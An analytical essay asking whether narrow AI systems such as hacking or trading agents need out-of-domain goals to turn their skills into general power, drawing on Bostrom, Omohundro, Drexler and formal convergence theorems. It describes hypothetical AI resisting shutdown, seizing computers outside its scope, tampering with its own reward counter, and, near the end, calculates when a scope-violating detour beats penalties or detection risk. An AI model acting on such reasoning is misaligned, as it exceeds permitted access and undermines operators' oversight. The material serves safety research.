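# Does a narrow AI system need goals outside its field to turn its skill into power?

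## What does it mean to turn a narrow skill into general power?

A narrow AI system performs well in one field of tasks and badly, or not at all, outside it. That field, such as finding flaws in software or trading shares, is the system's domain, and people judge the system's success by its performance there. Improving most skills only improves results within the domain. A better speech transcription program, for example, produces better transcripts. A few skills, though, produce things that are useful for almost any purpose, chiefly money, computing power, influence and access to other people's machines. These skills are convertible, and conversion means using what they produce to gain abilities or control outside the domain. On one view, a system with a convertible skill gains general power only if it, or somebody it serves, has aims outside its domain.

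Two examples make this concrete. A hacking system searches software for flaws and exploits them. It reads the code of a web server, say, finds a place where the server fails to check who is asking for a file, and writes a short program that uses the omission to get in. Its operators score it by the flaws it finds or the machines it enters. A trading system takes in prices and news, places orders to buy and sell securities, and scores well when the day ends in profit. Both produce something that keeps its value elsewhere. An administrator's password opens the payroll records as readily as the file the system was looking for, and a dollar earned on bond futures pays for anything a dollar pays for. (The word "hacking" can cover more than software. Schneier (2021), in *Hackers Used to Be Humans. Soon, AIs Will Hack Humanity*, applies it to loopholes in social, economic and political systems,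 and on that usage some trading would count too. The hacking system in this example works on software alone.)

Chess engines show that a skill can far exceed any human's without being easy to convert into power. The best engines have ratings above 3600 on the Elo scale, which ranks players by their wins and losses, according to Stafford's *Superhuman intelligence already exists*. The highest human rating ever is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, and a strong club player has about 1800, so the engines' lead over Carlsen is roughly two thirds of his lead over the club player. But winning games doesn't give an engine money or computers. A person who secretly consults an engine in a prize tournament does make money from it, but the person does the converting, and someone else provides the prize fund. How strong a skill is and how convertible it is are therefore separate matters, and even someone who is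 mediocre at breaking into computers has far more to convert than a chess engine does.

### Bostrom's six superpowers

The best-known list of skills that matter beyond their own field is in *Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014). He listed six strategically important tasks and called a system's ability at one of them a "superpower" if the system excels sufficiently at it. He focused on tasks because, he argued, familiar measures of intelligence reveal little about what a machine could achieve in practice. Even if we knew that a future AI had an IQ of 6,455, he wrote, we would have no idea what it could do.

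| Superpower | The skill | Uses that Bostrom lists |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Programming AI systems, research on improving minds | Raising the system's own intelligence |
| Strategizing | Planning, forecasting and setting priorities for a distant goal | Reaching distant goals, overcoming intelligent opponents |
| Social manipulation | Modelling people and persuading them | Recruiting human helpers, talking a gatekeeper into releasing a confined system, swaying states and organizations |
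| Hacking | Finding and exploiting security flaws | Taking computing power over the internet, escaping confinement, stealing money, seizing infrastructure or military robots |
| Technology research | Designing advanced technologies, such as biotechnology | Military force, surveillance, space colonization |
| Economic productivity | Intellectual work that earns money | Wealth, which buys influence, services and hardware |

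The hacking system has its own row, and the trading system fits, a little loosely, under economic productivity. The rows are less alike than the table suggests, because hacking and economic productivity yield goods that somebody can store and pass on, while strategizing is the skill of deciding what to do with such goods. In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman sorted the same list by occupation. They matched hacking, technology research and economic productivity to the jobs of engineers, scientists and middle managers, and strategizing to the work of leaders of companies and countries. A system could be excellent at engineering but have no talent for leadership.

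Bostrom was unsure whether such a lopsided system would stay lopsided. He thought that building a machine with any one superpower was probably "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as building general intelligence. He could still imagine an engineering AI, expert at simulating molecules, that turned a user's rough description into designs for new computers or weapons and had no other skills. But to do that work properly, he thought, the machine might have to interpret what the user meant, foresee how a design would behave in use, cope with unexpected faults and procure materials, all of which would require knowing a great deal besides chemistry. He also described how a system could get from one skill to the rest. A system good at AI research could give itself the abilities it lacked, and one good at strategy could arrange for human researchers to improve it.

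Bostrom sets a very high standard for a superpower. For intelligence amplification, technology research and economic productivity, a system must substantially exceed the rest of civilization combined. For the other three, he compares the system with its opponents, such as security experts for hacking. A system can turn a narrow skill into power without meeting this standard. For example, an agent no better than a competent criminal can break into a badly maintained server. But Bostrom's point that power is relative to opponents still applies. General power is the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, including against opposition, so how much of it a stock of money or machines confers depends on who is trying to take the stock away.

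### Exercising, holding, spending

Turning a narrow skill into general power takes three steps. First, the system uses its skill. Next, the system or someone else holds what the skill produces, and finally whoever holds it uses it for something outside the skill's domain.

Tests measure how well a system exercises its skill. In a typical hacking test, the testers set up an isolated computer with a known flaw and hide a short string of text on it. If the system breaks in and reports the string, the testers record a success. They then delete the computer, so the system keeps nothing from the break-in.

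To hold the yield, a system needs lasting control, which differs from legal ownership. A hacking system keeps its access to a machine as long as it has a working password or has left a program there that lets it return. If it relies on the password, it loses access when the owner changes it. A trading system can put an account's whole balance into any security on the market, yet it may be unable to move any of that money to a bank. A system can also lose control because other people react. In *Superintelligence 8*, a discussion thread on Bostrom's book, one reader imagined a trading AI that gathered a significant share of the world's wealth. Another replied that the world would close its stock markets for good before it tolerated such dominance by a single actor.

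A narrow skill leaves its domain when the system spends what it has gained on something outside that domain. The hacking system uses a captured server to run an unrelated program, or sells the access. The trading system's profit pays for a laboratory or a lobbying campaign. A trading system that puts today's profit into tomorrow's trades is still spending inside its domain, and so is a hacking system that uses a stolen password to reach the next machine on its list. Either can continue and grow for a long time without turning its skill into general power.

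A system may therefore use its skill every day without having any part in spending what it earns. Suppose that a pension fund runs the trading system, allows it only to place orders, and moves the profits each night to an account that the system cannot touch. The fund then uses the money to pay pensioners. The system's skill produced the money, but the fund chose what to do with it. The reader who imagined the very rich trading AI assumed the same division of labour when he wrote that the wealth would give significant power to the system's masters.

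A trading system's rental of more computers to trade faster is harder to classify, because the system gains control of something outside its domain solely to do better within it. Whether a system does this, and how far it goes, depends on what it is pursuing, so we next need terms for describing goals.

### Goals, and four kinds of narrowness

A system pursues a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal because it helps with a final goal. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives the example of filling out a tax return. Hardly anyone has a drive to do this, but people do it to avoid trouble that would get in the way of much else they care about. Bostrom's wider thesis, instrumental convergence, is that a few instrumental goals, such as gaining resources, serve almost any final goal.

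Saying that a machine has goals need not imply that it has feelings or desires. Under Barak and Edelman's behavioural test, an agent has a goal if the simplest explanation of its past actions is that it was trying to achieve that goal within its constraints. The test is practical, but it can miss some goals. For example, two trading systems could place identical orders for a year while one of them was working towards something the orders did not reveal.

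A final goal is in-domain if success is defined wholly within the domain, as with a test score or a day's trading profit. An outside aim is a final goal about something beyond the domain, and either the system or its user may hold it. The pension fund, for example, has a harmless outside aim.

A system can be narrow in its final goal, in what it knows, in what it can do, or in how far ahead it plans. It can be narrow in any one of these ways without being narrow in the others.

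We can infer little about a system's intelligence from how narrow its goal is. Bostrom saw nothing paradoxical in a superintelligent machine whose sole final goal was to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. He argued that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what its final goal could be.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that systems trained in a specialized field are unlikely to have the general knowledge they would need to escape human control, provided that developers choose the field carefully and leave out expertise in persuasion and hacking. The hacking system fails that condition by design. The paper adds that this protection could fail even for a well-chosen field if several narrow systems with complementary skills colluded, or if one of them found a way to create a more capable version of itself.

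A system's action space is the set of things it can do, whatever its goal. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 software tools for AI agents, treats action space as separate from how independently an agent works and how complex a goal it can pursue. The tools an operator connects, such as one for sending e-mail or placing orders, determine the action space. Independence depends on how the operator configures the agent, and goal complexity depends largely on the agent's memory and underlying model. So an operator who gives the trading system a tool for bank transfers widens its action space without changing its goal. The study also notes that AI agents can devise new trading strategies and adapt them better than older trade-execution software can, and an agent could do this without a wider action space than the old software had.

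A system's horizon is how far ahead in time it plans. Barak and Edelman count winning a chess game and picking today's mix of stocks to maximize next week's return as short-term goals, and devising a strategy to maximize a company's market value over the next decade as a long-term one. Their distinction also depends on how complex the plan is and how many other agents it involves, but "horizon" here refers only to time. A system with a short horizon can still accept a loss for a later gain. The chess program AlphaZero will give up its queen for an advantage many moves later, but all its planning ends with the game. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* expects any plan for taking control of humanity to be complex and take a long time, and therefore considers AI systems capable of long-term planning particularly dangerous.

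The chess engine is narrow in all four respects, which is probably why it makes people feel safe. A language model that can only answer questions in text has a tiny action space, but its knowledge may cover most of what people have written down. It may also plan. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) allows that a system that only answers questions can count as an agent that makes plans, and adds that its outputs may not directly show whether it does. A system with a tiny action space may still have a lot of influence. Bostrom thought a superintelligence would need only an ordinary screen and a human accomplice to read it.

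The word "narrow" needs the same care when applied to the hacking system. Many hacking agents of 2025 and 2026 are general-purpose language models given a narrow task. An agent called narrow because of its task may still have broad knowledge and access.

### The question

Conversion can do harm on a person's behalf or against everyone's wishes. Misuse is harm that a user intends and an AI system helps to cause, as when a thief uses the hacking system against a bank. Misalignment is a system's pursuit of goals that its developers and users did not intend, as when the hacking system, told to test one company's server, starts taking over other machines for a purpose nobody gave it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, separates the two by whether the adversary is the user or the AI. Its definitions are somewhat stricter,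 since misuse has to go against the developer's intent and a misaligned system has to cause the harm knowingly. It accepts that one case can be both, since a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it smuggle out its own weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

Bostrom's list covers what each skill could be used for, but not whether a system would have a motive to use it that way. When he describes how a superintelligence might take over the world, he assumes that it has a motive to do so, and he notes at the end of the chapter that "could" is different from "would". That difference is the central problem for a narrow system. Suppose a system has a convertible skill and a final goal within its domain, and its user's aims also stay within that domain. Anyone who holds that conversion needs outside aims must say that this system's skill can't turn into general power.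 They must also find an outside aim, in the system or in a person, behind every case where a narrow skill did turn into general power. One clear case without such an aim would refute their view.

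## Why think that conversion needs aims outside the domain?

A locksmith could open most of the front doors in her street, but her neighbours sleep well anyway, because they assume she has no reason to go in. The case for requiring outside aims rests on the same gap between being able to do something and doing it. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A skill is only a capacity. A system that can break into servers need not do anything with them.
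2. Spending what the skill produces outside the domain is a further act, separate from using the skill.
3. A further act needs a reason.
4. A system that cares only about its domain has no reason to act outside it.
5. So whenever a narrow skill does turn into general power, the reason comes from an outside aim, held by the system or by its user.

Suppose the trading system's only final goal is today's profit, and it closes the day two million dollars up. That money could buy a local newspaper, but skill at trading alone gives the system no reason to buy one, and owning one can't raise a profit that is already fixed. If the money is spent on a newspaper, somebody presumably wanted the newspaper or something it could get them.

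The first two premises are hard to dispute. The third has exceptions, since a badly written hacking program may copy itself onto far more machines than its author planned, without anyone having a reason for it. The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise, which is ambiguous.

### Two readings

Suppose the trading system's goal is this year's profit, and it pays for a lobbying campaign against a tax on share dealing. Does it have an aim outside its domain? It is trying to change a law, which is well outside trading, but only because the tax would cut its profit. Its final goal is still this year's profit.

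On a broad reading, instrumental goals count as aims outside the domain. The lobbying system then has an aim outside trading, which is consistent with the claim that conversion needs one. But any system that deliberately spends money on a campaign has the campaign as an instrumental goal, so only accidental conversion could count against the claim. That makes the claim close to a truism. It also gives a developer no reassurance, because a developer who knows that a system's final goal lies inside its domain still can't tell where the system will act.

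On a strict reading, only final goals count as outside aims. The claim could then be false, because the lobbying system would be a counterexample if such a system could exist. If the claim is true, developers can prevent conversion by keeping both a system's final goals and its users' aims inside its domain. Outside aims were defined earlier as final goals, so from here on the claim that conversion needs outside aims means the strict reading.

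The argument seems stronger than it is if "reason" changes meaning between the third and fourth premises. The third premise is plausible because it counts any reason, including an instrumental one. But then the fourth premise has to rule out instrumental reasons too, which requires that nothing outside the domain would ever help the system inside it. That isn't obvious, and it depends on what the system is working on and for how long.

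### Resources and will

Political scientists study a related problem in states, which often have large resources and achieve little with them. *Power Analysis and World Politics* (Baldwin, 1979) called this the "paradox of unrealized power". Observers count a country's bombs and money, predict that it will get its way, and then watch it lose to a much weaker opponent, as the United States did in Vietnam.

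One of the two explanations Baldwin considered is that a state fails to convert its resources into influence because it lacks the skill or the will to use them. This explanation fits the argument for outside aims well, since it treats will as a separate requirement that no amount of resources can replace. A trading system with a full account and nothing it wants to buy would be like a state with bombs it won't use.

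But Baldwin objected to this explanation. He preferred the other one, that the resources don't suit the task, which he compared to holding a great bridge hand in a game of poker. Resources that work for one purpose may be useless or even harmful for another. Nuclear weapons can deter a nuclear attack, but a candidate for mayor of New Haven who threatened voters with them would certainly lose. He therefore argued that nobody can judge what a resource is worth without specifying who is trying to get whom to do what. He also thought political resources were much harder to exchange than economic ones. The owner of an oil field can exchange it for a factory without much trouble, but a state that can deter a nuclear attack can't easily use that ability to gain leadership of the Third World.

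Some resources are still more flexible than others. Baldwin expected money, time, information and a reputation for credible threats to rank high, and hula hoops to rank low. The trading system produces money and the hacking system can steal information, so both can obtain resources he expected to rank high. But a stolen payroll file is more useful for fraud than for winning an election, and it may get its holder arrested. So an outside aim is not enough for conversion, even if it is necessary.

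Baldwin's cases can't settle whether an aim outside the domain is necessary on the strict reading. In the explanation he rejected, will is only a willingness to use what one has, for any purpose, so a government that seizes a port only to protect its trade has plenty of will. Every state he discusses also has purposes of its own, so his examples don't show what would happen to resources whose holder had no purpose beyond a narrow task.

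### Short-term goals

Barak and Edelman's 2022 essay offers firmer support for the fourth premise, though it concerns the time horizon of a system's goals rather than their domain. Barak and Edelman asked whether AI systems might take control of the world from people. They count this as a long-term goal, unlike picking stocks for next week, because it might involve founding companies to raise large sums, winning political campaigns in several countries and building laboratories in secret. Nearly all of these steps convert one resource into another.

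A system with short-term goals can still act in the world. Barak and Edelman include systems that drive cars and place trades, and hacking fits too, because a tester can check at once whether a break-in worked. This is why they matched hacking and economic productivity to engineers and managers, not to leaders. People can judge an engineer's bridge design before it is built, but they can't confidently judge a leader's ten-year strategy until it has been carried out. Barak and Edelman expected most of AI's power to come from systems that do work like the engineer's, which, they wrote, "cannot by design have any long-term goals".

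Barak and Edelman accepted that somebody might nevertheless build a capable AI with long-term goals. But they argued that for people to lose control, AIs with long-term goals would have to be the only powerful ones in several key domains. Otherwise people could use short-term AI systems to defend themselves. They therefore compared two firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other run entirely by AI. The chief executive can ask an AI adviser how a decision would improve revenue or market share, and then judge the answer. The owners of the all-AI firm have to follow a strategy that nobody can explain to them. Barak and Edelman doubted that this firm would have much of an advantage.

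One of Barak and Edelman's reasons is that intelligence helps less the further ahead one looks. Heavy computation improves weather forecasts for days or weeks ahead, but beyond that a simple average does about as well, and they thought business and politics were similar. They also cited scores from the Swedish army's entrance exams. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean and chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees about 0.85, although the executives earned three times as much. They argued that if leadership depended mainly on processing information, leaders would come from the top 0.1 percent.

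The Swedish figures seem to be weak evidence about a future AI. Boards also choose executives for other qualities, which lowers the average score even if more intelligence would help every one of them. The scores also cover only the human range. The comparison with weather is better, but a plan doesn't always need a forecast, since someone who accumulates money and allies is prepared for many futures without knowing which will come.

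Another reason comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Suppose the reward arrives only after H steps and each step has a probability p of leading to a dead end. The system then reaches the reward with probability (1 − p)^H. If p is 1 percent, it succeeds 37 percent of the time over 100 steps, but only about 4 times in 100,000 over 1,000 steps, which leaves it very little to learn from. Chess programs avoid much of this problem because the rules limit their moves and they can return to any position and try again. A hacking system that practises on isolated computers can largely avoid it too, since the testers can restore the machine after each attempt, but nobody can rerun a lobbying campaign in the same way.

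For the fourth premise, though, the most useful part of the essay is an example about an AI programmer. Its developers reward it whenever its code passes a set of tests, and later it also writes the tests for its own future work. It could deliberately write one faulty test, taking a low score on the current task to collect easy rewards from then on. Barak and Edelman thought it wouldn't, because training had maximized the reward on each task separately and not the total over many tasks. By the same logic, a trading system trained on single days wouldn't give up profit today to buy influence that would only help it next year.

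This holds only if training produces the goal it rewards. Barak and Edelman conceded in a footnote that training on short episodes could accidentally produce a system with long-term goals, but they expected that preventing this would be easier than giving the right goals to an AI built to care about the long term. Several replies to their essay described ways such accidental goals might arise.

Another of their footnotes raises doubts about how long people would remain useful partners. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a human and a chess engine consistently beat engines playing alone. No major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since AlphaZero, and they presume this is because the human would now be superfluous. This doesn't contradict their argument, since chess is a short-term task by their definition, but it means their case for human control depends on long-term strategy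 staying unlike chess.

### Hours, not years

Measurements from 2026 fit Barak and Edelman's picture of AI as a short-term worker, at least at first sight. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, publishes a "time horizon" for each leading model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task at which it expects the model to succeed with a given reliability, such as half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs. In May 2026, METR added a figure of at least 16 hours, or two working days, for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Barak and Edelman's examples of long-term goals run to a decade or a generation.

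METR considers time-horizon estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tests. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) would take a person eight hours or more. The same analysis estimates that horizons have doubled every 89 days since 2024. At that pace, seven doublings would take about twenty months and turn a 16-hour horizon into one of 2,048 hours, roughly a working year. It would be rash to count on this, since the trend may slow and the tests can't measure horizons that long. But horizons have been growing quickly, so short ones may not keep systems safe for long.

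A more basic problem with using these figures as a test is that METR measures how much human work a task contains, not how far ahead a system plans. An executive can approve a merger in a one-line e-mail as part of a ten-year plan, while a bookkeeper may need 16 hours to reconcile accounts without planning past the end of the week. A long METR horizon also shows that a model can finish long tasks, not that it has long-term goals. So the figures support Barak and Edelman's view of what AI systems can do today, but they provide very little evidence about what the systems pursue.

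A goal can also be in-domain without being short-term. A trading system that maximized a fund's profit over the next thirty years would have a goal wholly inside its domain, but the goal would be long-term by Barak and Edelman's definition, and money spent on lobbying would have ample time to pay off. Their argument therefore supports the fourth premise only where a system's goal is both in-domain and short-term.

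### Bounded services

The engineer K. Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that advanced AI could be a large collection of services rather than a single agent with plans of its own. Each service would perform a bounded task, which means delivering a definite result with limited resources in a limited time. One service could design an engine, and another could help develop new services.

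His main example is Google's translation system. Its only goal is to translate the sentence it has received, and that goal wouldn't grow however intelligent the system became. In *Book Review* (2019), a sympathetic account of the book, Scott Alexander added that even a superintelligent translation service would just translate very well, without wanting to become better at it.

Drexler got this result from Bostrom's own premises. If intelligence and goals can be combined freely, great intelligence can go with a small goal. He pointed out that instrumental convergence applies to many final goals but not all, and that the goals it applies to concern the future. A system with one sentence to translate gains nothing by protecting itself or acquiring computers for later. Doing so would waste resources, so developers who optimize the service for cost and speed can train the behaviour away, along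 with any planning unrelated to the task.

On this account, broad knowledge isn't dangerous in itself. A good translator has to know something about chemistry, sport and human motives, but it uses that knowledge to translate. Drexler contrasted such a service with autonomous corporations that used similar understanding to maximize profit without constraint, which he thought could create enormous risks. The trading system performs a bounded service if it is asked to sell a block of shares by four o'clock at the best available price, but it is much closer to one of Drexler's corporations if it is told to make as much money as it can, with no end date and no limit on its methods.

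Drexler also anticipated the argument's conclusion about users. He thought it natural that organizations using AI services would pursue resources and other instrumental goals, even though the services had no reason to. For example, a bank may aim to grow every year while the service that executes its trades has no goals beyond the end of the trading day.

Drexler's account casts some doubt on the third premise, that a further act needs a reason. He expected an economy full of AI services to acquire resources and improve its technology even if no single system planned this, because useful services attract money and hardware and competition drives out inferior ones. He called such tendencies "tropisms", after the way plants grow towards light, and warned against mistaking them for a will. In his description, however, most of the separate steps serve some client's purpose, so human aims still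 drive the overall trend even if nobody planned it.

In 2019, Alexander questioned how well this describes the systems that people actually build. Some tasks, such as planning a defence against nuclear attack, have few precedents and seem to need general intelligence. Drexler answered that this would still be a service, even if it required new kinds of AI. Alexander also wondered whether agents might be easier to train than services, because practice in simulated worlds could produce agent-like drives, much as evolution did in humans. If services turned out to be less effective than agents, people would be under pressure to build agents. One reader of the review expected trading systems to make this change first, since financial firms already used programs that kept learning while in use. Another doubted it, because a program can learn from prices without modelling human psychology in any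 depth.

The hacking agents of 2025 and 2026 fit Drexler's account less well than the translator does. When the agent is a general-purpose language model, only an operator's instructions limit its task. Training a system only to translate can remove behaviour that doesn't help it translate, but a model trained on thousands of different tasks keeps whatever those tasks require, even when it is instructed to test a single server. An operator can still limit the agent's time and access, but this restricts the actions available to it without changing its goals.

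Even for a true service, Drexler defended a narrower claim than the fourth premise. He recalled the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarking, around 1990, that a system could serve a goal as narrow as playing the best possible chess by turning all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery. That goal lies entirely within chess, so caring only about the domain does not protect against this. The protection comes from limits on time and resources, as when someone asks for a good move within a minute on one computer. Steve Omohundro's imagined chess robot is a better-known version of Minsky's idea.

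Those limits have to be tight. Drexler wrote that pursuing *longer-term* instrumental goals would bring a bounded task no net benefit, which leaves open whether shorter-term ones would. A hacking system with six hours to search a company's network has no use for a laboratory that takes two years to build, but it may have a use for a second server that it can capture in ten minutes and that doubles its speed for the remaining time.

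## Can a goal inside the domain give a reason to gather resources outside it?

The second server would let the hacking system find more flaws before its six hours ran out. Since finding flaws is all the system cares about, that gives it a reason to take the server. This suggests that a system can care only about its domain and still have a reason to gather resources outside it, because they can help with its work in the domain. If so, the fourth premise is false as it stands.

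### The chess robot

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that an AI system with a harmless goal can still do harm. He opened the conference version of the paper (Omohundro, 2008) with the example of a chess-playing robot. Without special precautions, he argued, it would resist attempts to turn it off, break into other machines to copy itself, and take resources without regard for anyone's safety.

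Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, gave the robot a more exact goal: to win as many games as possible against good players. That goal is in-domain, since only chess results count towards it. The robot needs computing power to choose its moves, and money would buy it chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to get both. Nothing in its goal counts against breaking into computers or robbing banks to get them. It also has a reason to stop anyone from unplugging it, because it couldn't win games while unplugged. It would even resist a programmer who wanted it to play checkers as well, since it would then play less chess.

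Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom built on this work in his instrumental convergence thesis, but he claimed only that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue such instrumental goals. His argument that an agent has a reason to survive covers only agents whose final goals extend some way into the future. He also thought that more intelligent agents were more likely to notice their instrumental reasons, so a system could have such a reason and never act on it.

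The phrase "as many games as possible" matters in Omohundro's example because it sets no end date and no number of wins that would be enough. One of his arguments for acquiring resources early is that the system can then use them for longer. This argument has little force for a robot that cares only about its current game, which has ten minutes left.

Much also depends on how the designers specify the goal. In *AGI-08 Talk*, a transcript of a 2008 lecture, Omohundro (2009) pointed out that a chess robot will contain some counter for the games it has won. If its goal is to make that number as large as possible, it can give up chess and simply increase the number. He thought designers could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of what they want to happen in the world. But a hacking system that aims at a test score still faces this problem. The score is in-domain by definition, but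 it may be stored on a computer the system was never supposed to access.

### The Riemann hypothesis

There is always another game of chess to win, but a mathematical problem can be finished. The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture about a mathematical function that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed, and a valid proof would settle it. Yet *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) recounts, from a standard AI textbook, that Minsky speculated an AI trying to prove it might consume the Earth to build supercomputers that could search through proofs more efficiently. In the Alignment Forum's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, the machine converts all the matter in the solar system into computing hardware and exterminates humanity in the process. That entry names Minsky only as a possible source of the idea. Drexler remembered him telling the story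 about chess, so it has probably changed in the retelling.

The machine in this story has one goal, to find a proof, and would have no further use for the solar system after finding it. It has a reason to take so much because nobody knows how long the search will take. Dismantling a planet for more hardware would waste time if the machine could find the proof by the end of the afternoon with what it has, but could be worthwhile if the search would otherwise take a thousand years, particularly if someone might switch the machine off in the meantime. A goal that can be finished therefore gives less protection against resource gathering than it seems to, unless the task is also easy or the deadline is close.

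Both stories assume that the machine can do these things. They are meant to isolate its motive, and they are persuasive on that narrower point.

### A world divided into regions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares replaced the imagined machine with a mathematical agent and worked out when its best plan would involve acting in places its goal does not concern. Their world has *n* regions, each in some state *sᵢ*, and the agent chooses an action in every region at each step. It also divides a pool of resources, which can stand for energy, matter or technology, among the regions. The resources it puts into a region determine which actions it can take there, and each action may use up resources or produce new ones. Regions affect one another only through this shared pool.

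The agent assigns a value *Uᵢ(sᵢ)* to the state of each region and adds the values up:

U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

Only the final state counts. The agent compares every sequence of actions that its resources allow and carries out one with the highest total. The theorems need four further definitions:

- The agent is *indifferent* to region *i* if *Uᵢ* has the same value whatever state the region is in.
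- A *null action* produces no new resources.
- A *cheap lunch* is a series of actions in one region that may need resources but never uses any up, and that produces new ones at least once. If it needs no resources to begin with, it is a *free lunch*.
- A cheap lunch is *compatible* with a plan for the other regions if it needs only resources that the plan leaves free.

An in-domain goal fits this scheme neatly, because the agent cares about one region, its domain, and is indifferent to the rest.

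The first theorem is weak. If the agent has an optimal plan, and a compatible cheap lunch exists in a region to which it is indifferent, then at least one optimal plan gathers resources there. Adding the cheap lunch changes nothing the agent cares about, so the plan scores the same as before, and the agent has no reason to prefer taking the resources over leaving them.

Theorem 2, the important one, gives conditions under which *every* optimal plan gathers resources from region *i*. Let *u* be the best result the agent can achieve elsewhere without any resources from that region. The theorem applies if some plan would achieve more than *u* elsewhere but needs extra resources, and a compatible cheap lunch in region *i* would supply them. Any plan that takes nothing from the region scores at most *u* elsewhere, and the plan that uses its resources scores more. Since the region's own state doesn't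 affect the total, the second plan is better overall.

Theorem 3 extends the result to an agent that cares a little about the region. The agent still gathers resources there whenever the better plan's value exceeds *u* by more than Δuᵢ, the difference in value between the best and worst states the region could be in.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy world in which each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or spend a unit of energy to flip a 0 to a 1. It tries to end with as many 1s as possible in the regions it values. Suppose its home region reads 0000 and a neighbouring region it is indifferent to reads 1010. If it uses only its home region, the best it can do is burn two bits to flip the other two, ending with two 1s. If it burns all four of the neighbouring region's bits, it can flip all four of its own,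 so every optimal plan takes energy from the neighbouring region.

Caring slightly about the neighbouring region doesn't change this. If a 1 there is worth a tenth of a 1 at home, the whole region is worth at most 0.4, and the agent gains 2 by burning it. Even an agent that valued both regions equally would turn the 0s in the pattern 1010 into 1s or burn them for energy, so anyone who lived next door and liked the pattern would lose it.

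In this model, indifference to the region outside the domain removes only the agent's reasons to hold back, so it is not the safeguard that the fourth premise takes it to be. A strong enough preference for leaving that region as it is would restrain the agent, but that preference is itself a final goal about something outside the domain. An outside goal can therefore prevent an agent from turning its skill into power, as well as lead it to do so.

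### What the theorems assume

Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede that their mathematics is not difficult and that the theorems will seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro convincing. Their agent always finds the best plan, which no real system can do, so they accept that the model is unsuited to predicting when a limited system would start to behave this way. The agent also stands outside its own world, so the model can represent its destruction, or an improvement in its intelligence, only crudely.

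For a narrow system, the treatment of time may matter most. Since only the final state counts, a slow plan is no worse for the agent than a fast one, so it can gather resources for as long as it likes before pursuing what it values. A hacking system with a six-hour limit can't, and Drexler's bounded services depend on that difference.

Some critics doubted that a powerful agent would bother with people's resources, given how much energy and matter there is elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares replied that the agent will take what is here as well, unless taking it uses more resources than it yields. They estimated that a square metre of land receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day. Other critics expected intelligent agents to trade and cooperate, but the model allows for this only while trade brings in more than force would. Which brings in more depends on the system's skills.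 A trading system that needs computers will probably find it cheapest to rent them, whereas a hacking system's skill makes theft easier.

Philosophers have since disputed how much such results establish. Thorstad examines this paper's results, among others, in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. Tarsney (2025) built a formal framework in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* and found at least some truth in the claim that power is a convergent instrumental goal, but he thought the claim might have limited predictive value.

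### When a detour pays

A little arithmetic puts the missing deadline back. The numbers here are only an illustration. Suppose that a hacking agent has *T* hours and finds one flaw an hour. It could instead spend the first *k* hours seizing computers outside its permitted scope, finding no flaws in that time, and then work *m* times as fast. Staying in scope yields *T* flaws and the detour yields *m(T − k)*. The detour therefore pays only if

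m(T − k) > T, that is, T > mk/(m − 1).

If the detour takes 10 hours and doubles the agent's speed, it helps only if the agent has more than 20 hours in total. With 12 hours, the agent would find 4 flaws by taking the detour and 12 by staying. With the same goal and 100 hours, it would find 180 by taking the detour and 100 by staying.

The operators may also penalize the agent for leaving the permitted scope. If they deduct a fixed *c* flaws, the threshold rises to (mk + c)/(m − 1), so a penalty of 30 flaws moves it from 20 hours to 50. If instead they have a probability *q* of catching the agent and canceling everything it has found, the expected yield of the detour falls to (1 − q)m(T − k), and a 25 percent chance of losing everything moves the threshold from 20 hours to 30.

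| Hours available | Flaws found in scope | Detour at no cost | Detour with a penalty of 30 | Detour with a 25% risk of losing everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 4 | −26 | 3 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | −10 | 15 |
| 50 | 50 | 80 | 50 | 60 |
| 100 | 100 | 180 | 150 | 135 |

With a fixed penalty, the job only has to be longer before the detour is worthwhile, because the gain from working faster grows with the length of the job and the penalty doesn't. If the detour carries a risk of losing everything, the expected loss grows too, because a longer job puts more at stake. For an agent that would multiply its speed by m, the detour is never worthwhile once that risk reaches 1 − 1/m, however long the job. This threshold is 50 percent for an agent that would double its speed, but 90 percent for one that would work ten times as fast.

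The threshold also depends heavily on how long the detour takes and how much it speeds up the agent. If seizing computers takes 10 hours and makes the agent ten times as fast, it saves time on any job that would otherwise take more than about 11 hours. If it makes the agent only 10 percent faster, the job has to be longer than 110 hours. If capturing a server takes ten minutes and doubles the agent's speed, it saves time on any job longer than 20 minutes.

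Extra speed doesn't help when there is nothing left to find. If the permitted network contains only 60 flaws, an agent with 100 hours will find them all without help. A quota has a similar effect. Herbert Simon proposed in 1956 that an agent might "satisfice", accepting any plan that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. An agent that needs 50 flaws in 100 hours can reach its quota by staying in scope, so it gains nothing from the detour. But the detour also reaches the quota, and the goal doesn't rule it out, much as in the first theorem. Benson-Tilsen and Soares add that building a powerful agent to do the job is also a reliable way to satisfice.

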